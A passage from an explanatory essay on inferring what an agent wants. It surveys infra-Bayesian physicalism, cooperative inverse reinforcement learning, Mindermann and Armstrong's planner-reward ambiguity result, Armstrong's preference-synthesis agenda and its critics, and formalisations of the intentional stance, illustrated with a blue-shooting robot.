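*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. It replaces the bridge transform with a *conservative* one. Roughly, the original keeps every set $\alpha$ that passes the test, while the conservative version keeps only the largest. For the unlinked lamp, the largest set is $\{0, 1\}$, so the program definitely isn't running. The result for the linked lamp doesn't change. The agent that dislikes the program now expects a loss of 0 with the unlinked lamp and 10 with the linked one, so it can act on its preference.

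In effect, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless its hypothesis implies that the program must be. People usually make the same assumption about stones. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because an agent that doesn't know of any connection between a program and the world becomes confident that there is none.

The drawback appears when the agent learns something. Suppose the agent starts with no idea what the program returns, then becomes certain that the program returns 0. The lamp is still off and unlinked, but the only result the agent considers possible is now 0, so the program goes from definitely not running to definitely running. Under the original transform, learning more could only narrow the possibilities, but here it has introduced a new one. The agent that dislikes the program has gone from a loss of 0 to 10 by learning what the program returns.

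Kosoy and Appel's point that the agent is part of the physical world softens this, because an agent that has worked out the result in full has presumably run the program or something equivalent. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses this idea. An agent that wants to know whether somebody would suffer in a certain situation can rely on rough generalisations and avoid a detailed simulation that would itself be the suffering. But in the lamp example, the verdict changes even though the hypothesis doesn't describe any such calculation.

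Kosoy thinks the old principle also remains as a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but any confidence that a program isn't running has to come from its starting assumptions.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, and says that one can even see it as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations. The new name suits the theory better because, although the robot's body is ordinary physics, the agent locates itself using computations and can care only about them.

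In April 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* described the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Researchers still had to define regret for a physicalist agent, meaning how much worse the agent does than it could have done, and prove limits on it. Work related to the parent theory, infra-Bayesian uncertainty, has continued. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) cites Kosoy's research on learning under this kind of uncertainty, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) deals directly with the parent theory. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites a paper by Kosoy on online learning, published in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

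## Whether the algorithm settles what the thing wants

People could agree on where the blue-shooting robot ends, which effects count as its outputs and which loop it runs, and still disagree about what it wants. They could already predict every shot, so more observation wouldn't tell them anything new about its behaviour.

### A person who knows her own values

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Armstrong's example of the one-variable form, avoids this disagreement by design. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot. Before the game starts, chance selects a parameter $\theta$, which determines how much each outcome is worth. The human observes $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each value was. They then act, and both receive the same reward,

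$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot does well only by giving the human what she values, so it has a reason to find out $\theta$.

In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose all values of $\theta$ are equally likely beforehand and the actual value is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If there were no robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw two paperclips would guess that she strongly preferred them and make 90 more. Those would be worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of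 each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips but lets the robot infer that she is nearly indifferent.

An observer who sees her make one of each and thinks she is acting as if she were alone will conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. One who knows she is teaching the robot will conclude only that $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. This is why Armstrong said that knowing the procedure with $\theta$ left unspecified helps an observer work out what a person wants.

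The original game assumes a rational human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes this assumption, but the human still knows $\theta$. There is a correct answer about her values, however many mistakes she makes, because the game starts by selecting $\theta$. But no one selected a $\theta$ for the blue-shooting robot, and we don't know whether a human brain contains anything that plays the same role.

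### Three goals for one loop

Without a given $\theta$, an interpreter has to divide the robot's behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little the behaviour restricts this choice. They call the way of pursuing a goal a *planner*. A planner $p$ is any function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. A planner and a reward function are a *decomposition* of the policy $\pi$ if

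$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Let the robot have two possible situations, "blue registers" and "no blue", and two possible actions, "fire" and "move on". At least three decompositions fit its loop:

| Situation and action | Maximiser's reward | Minimiser's reward | Reward the planner ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue registers, fire | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue registers, move on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No blue, fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
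| No blue, move on | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The maximiser's planner picks the action with the highest reward, so the robot fires when it detects blue and otherwise moves on. The minimiser has the opposite rewards and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward, so it behaves the same way. Under this second decomposition, the robot hates firing at blue things but does it every time, and it loses a point at each step. In the last decomposition, the planner returns the same loop whatever reward function it receives, and the robot wants nothing.

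The planner that ignores rewards returns the loop for any reward function, even one that gives a point for dancing, so a wish to dance is compatible with everything the robot does. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial, but it shows more generally that a policy alone rules out no goal.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew about milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling every reward changes neither an agent's choices nor its ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. If the agent always acts optimally, an experimenter can remove some ambiguity by watching it in many environments. That doesn't help here, because the minimiser behaves exactly like the maximiser in every corridor, including one with a hologram.

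### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure how simple a decomposition is by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the shortest decomposition of some policy into a planner and a reward function takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so if the instruction to do this takes 20 bits, the policy takes at most 1,020. Suppose another instruction, of 30 bits, turns the policy into a planner that ignores rewards and pairs it with a reward of zero everywhere. This decomposition takes at most 1,050 bits, which is at most 50 more than the shortest one. Similar instructions produce the maximiser and the minimiser.

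Reversing a sensible decomposition also takes very little. Put a minus sign in front of the reward function, and let the new planner put another minus sign in front of any reward function it receives. The signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

A woman who wants company but is rather bad at getting it has a counterpart, about equally simple to describe, who wants to be alone and is bad at that in exactly the opposite way.

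These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent one that expresses the sensible decomposition as a single "0". Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their claims to languages in which the instructions above are short, a restriction that seems reasonable.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible decomposition of a human policy is more complicated than the silly ones, partly because a full account of someone's mistakes contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete planner would have to reproduce both effects. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. This is decent evidence for the conjecture, but the reversed decomposition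 would be a problem even if the conjecture were false.

### Looking inside

Mindermann and Armstrong give their interpreter only a policy, while the interpreter in Armstrong's earlier post has an algorithm. The algorithm helps rule out some decompositions. Suppose the program of Wei Dai's grid robot assigns −1 to each blue cell and searches for the action that leads to the highest total. If a decomposition has to go through the same steps as the program, the planner that ignores rewards no longer fits, because the program uses them. For the blue-shooting robot, that planner seems to be the only one of the three that fits, since the robot's loop never ranks actions. Alexander's view that the robot merely executes behaviours amounts to choosing this decomposition.

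But reading the grid robot's code doesn't rule out the reversed decomposition. An interpreter could claim that the robot loves blue cells, that its program records this love with a minus sign, and that its search looks for the worst outcome. Every step of the program would be the same. Most people would reject this reading because they assume that a thing wants whatever its search tries to increase. That is a good assumption about wanting, but it doesn't come from the code.

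Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that having preferences is a stance somebody takes towards an agent rather than a fact about the agent. People take similar stances towards each other because they share an evolved capacity for empathy. An AI without that capacity could predict humans perfectly and conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong thinks that conclusion wouldn't be wrong.

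The LessWrong user Veedrac replied that Armstrong was confusing a fact about notation with a fact about people. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony, and anyone who denies this is wrong about the world.

Veedrac's comparison works for temperature because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever numbers we use. Pain might play a similar role for people. If pain is bad for the person who feels it, we would be wrong to interpret her as loving it. We have no reason to think the blue-shooting robot feels anything, so Armstrong's view fits the robot better than it fits Veedrac.

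### Building the assumptions in

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an interpreter needs *normative assumptions* about an agent's goals or rationality, which no observation can supply. In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for choosing such assumptions. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as one in which an AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while humans supply the right assumptions.

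Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are in people's mental models. He starts with *partial preferences*, which compare situations in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. An AI could elicit them with short hypothetical questions. Long ones might create preferences that the person didn't have before. The AI would then:

1. give each partial preference a weight according to its strength;
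2. group similar ones and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered;
3. adjust the weights to reflect what the person wants to want, for example by giving less weight to a fear of flying that she would like to lose;
4. add everything up into a single utility function.

Armstrong says that this avoids the earlier impossibility result because mental models are part of the brain's internal process, not of behaviour. Two people who always act alike could therefore want different things. In his 2016 post, he said only that an interpreter would "possibly" use what $H$ is, but here the interpreter must use it. He acknowledges that he is *choosing* to call these features preferences, and that nothing in the universe forces anyone to agree.

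Armstrong's worked example in *Full toy model for preference learning* shows how much such a procedure can add. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. It dislikes letting an egg move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The procedure has to compare the two anyway, so it gives both categories the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive value, which Armstrong admits is odd. The robot's preferences also don't determine whether it should ignore a purple cube, treat it as partly red or put it in a bin of its own. Armstrong later worked on extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and said in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several.

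Charlie Steiner, who was sympathetic to the agenda, argued that the final utility function is in the AI's model of the human, not in the human. A human is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under a simplified description, so there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Steiner concluded that the AI should try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. However, how people want to be modelled is itself a preference that somebody has to interpret.

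Steiner also doubted that better prediction would reveal what people want. Values appear in descriptions more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. An AI rewarded only for accurate prediction will tend towards more detailed descriptions, which don't include wants. So although prediction is a good test of which algorithm a person runs, the most predictive description of her may not include her wants.

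Steiner also worried that the agenda contained too many hand-designed parts. People often say things about how they should reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so asking them how to combine their preferences could make the result worse. This seems a fair criticism of the third step in particular.

### A goal for every stone

Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems can be treated this way. They start with a system's policy and imagine an environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. This environment represents both what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve. An observer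 may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

Every system passes this test. A stone passes because there is an environment where success is certain whatever the stone does. McGregor and colleagues also show that a system's policy is the *only* best one for some environment exactly when the policy is deterministic. (The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).) For the blue-shooting robot, one such environment is one in which a single departure from the loop makes success impossible forever. No such environment exists for a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to fire, because if tossing the coin is best, then always firing is just as good.

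They accept that nobody would explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must behave exactly as it does. But they cannot yet say which attributions are better, and they suspect the answer will involve limits on memory and computing power.

Interpreting an agent is harder when its beliefs can vary as well as its goal. In a version of one of their examples, a robot fires twice at vases and can't see the results. Its first shot has a 90% chance of breaking a vase. If it does, another vase appears on the left, and if it doesn't, one appears on the right. A robot that wants to break at least one vase should aim its second shot to the right, because if the vase is on the left, it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were sure it had missed. An observer who thought the robot wanted to break as many vases as possible would wrongly conclude that it expected to find the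 vase on the right.

Looking at internal states narrows the possibilities here too. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them. For example, a robot that keeps no record of past rooms could hardly be interpreted as remembering where the vases were. But an observer still has to propose the problem the system is supposedly solving.

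### A robot bought for its heat

McGregor and colleagues take the lists of inputs and outputs as given, so they don't address the commenter's objection to Armstrong. If heat is an output, "wants to warm the room" remains a candidate, and some planner will make it fit the robot's behaviour. Removing heat from the model rules out rewarding warmth directly, since a reward function can score only the states and actions in the model. But a reward for every metre the robot travels would still favour much the same behaviour, because the motors produce heat whenever they run.

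Leaving heat out also needs a reason. Someone who calls the heat a by-product has already assumed that the robot is for something else. Suppose a museum bought the robot for its heat, to keep the pipes from freezing, and doesn't care what it shoots. The robot would run the same loop, but for the museum the shots would be the by-product.

A better approach is to keep heat in the model and check whether it affects what the robot does. If someone heats the corridor to 30 °C or cools it to 5 °C, the robot rolls and fires as before, because its loop has no temperature input. If someone puts a blue vase in view, the robot stops and shoots it. This is a reason to reject "wants to warm the room" that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the robot's purpose. The museum could accept it and still say that the robot is for heating.

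This test needs its own normative assumption, which is that a thing that wants something usually acts differently when it already has it. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem allows for a robot that wants warmth but is so inept that it never reacts to the temperature. Still, the assumption is much weaker than one about what the robot is for, and people make it about each other all the time.

The test can also miss goals that a programmer built in. Stagger rests between bursts of computing so that its heat won't destroy the prizes, but it has no thermometer and would rest just as long in a freezer. To see that the rests protect the prizes, an interpreter has to ask why the programmer put them there, so the test doesn't remove the question of what the program is for, at least in Stagger's case.

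### Hunger

Some wants, unlike wanting to warm the room, depend on the body. If we draw the boundary around a woman's brain, her hunger arrives as a signal from her body, and her algorithm includes something like a rule to look for food when the signal is strong. That rule fits both the goal of being nourished and the goal of making the signal stop. If she refused a pill that stopped the signal without feeding her, an interpreter would have some reason to think she wanted nourishment.

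Now suppose somebody connects the same brain to a body in which the signal is strong when she lacks water. At least at first, she follows the rule and goes to the kitchen for bread, which doesn't help. Her algorithm hasn't changed, but the signal now tracks a different need, much as the same thermostat circuit can control a boiler or an air conditioner. Two people could agree about every step of the algorithm and still disagree about whether she wants bread or whatever her body lacks.

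This supports the claim that the algorithm is only one aspect of a person, because an interpreter has to know what is at the other end of the nerve to find out what her hunger is about. It doesn't support the commenter's point about effects unrelated to the algorithm, since the body influences her hunger through an input channel.

A reader of Steiner's comments said that his own values weren't divorced from biology, because he wanted his body to stay healthy. Steiner answered that "healthy" is already a fairly abstract description. With today's medicine, a woman who wants to be healthy and a woman who wants to keep her organs as they are might choose the same treatment. With much better technology, the first might agree to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. A complete account of their algorithms would predict both answers, but an interpreter would still have to decide whether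 either woman was mistaken about what she wanted.
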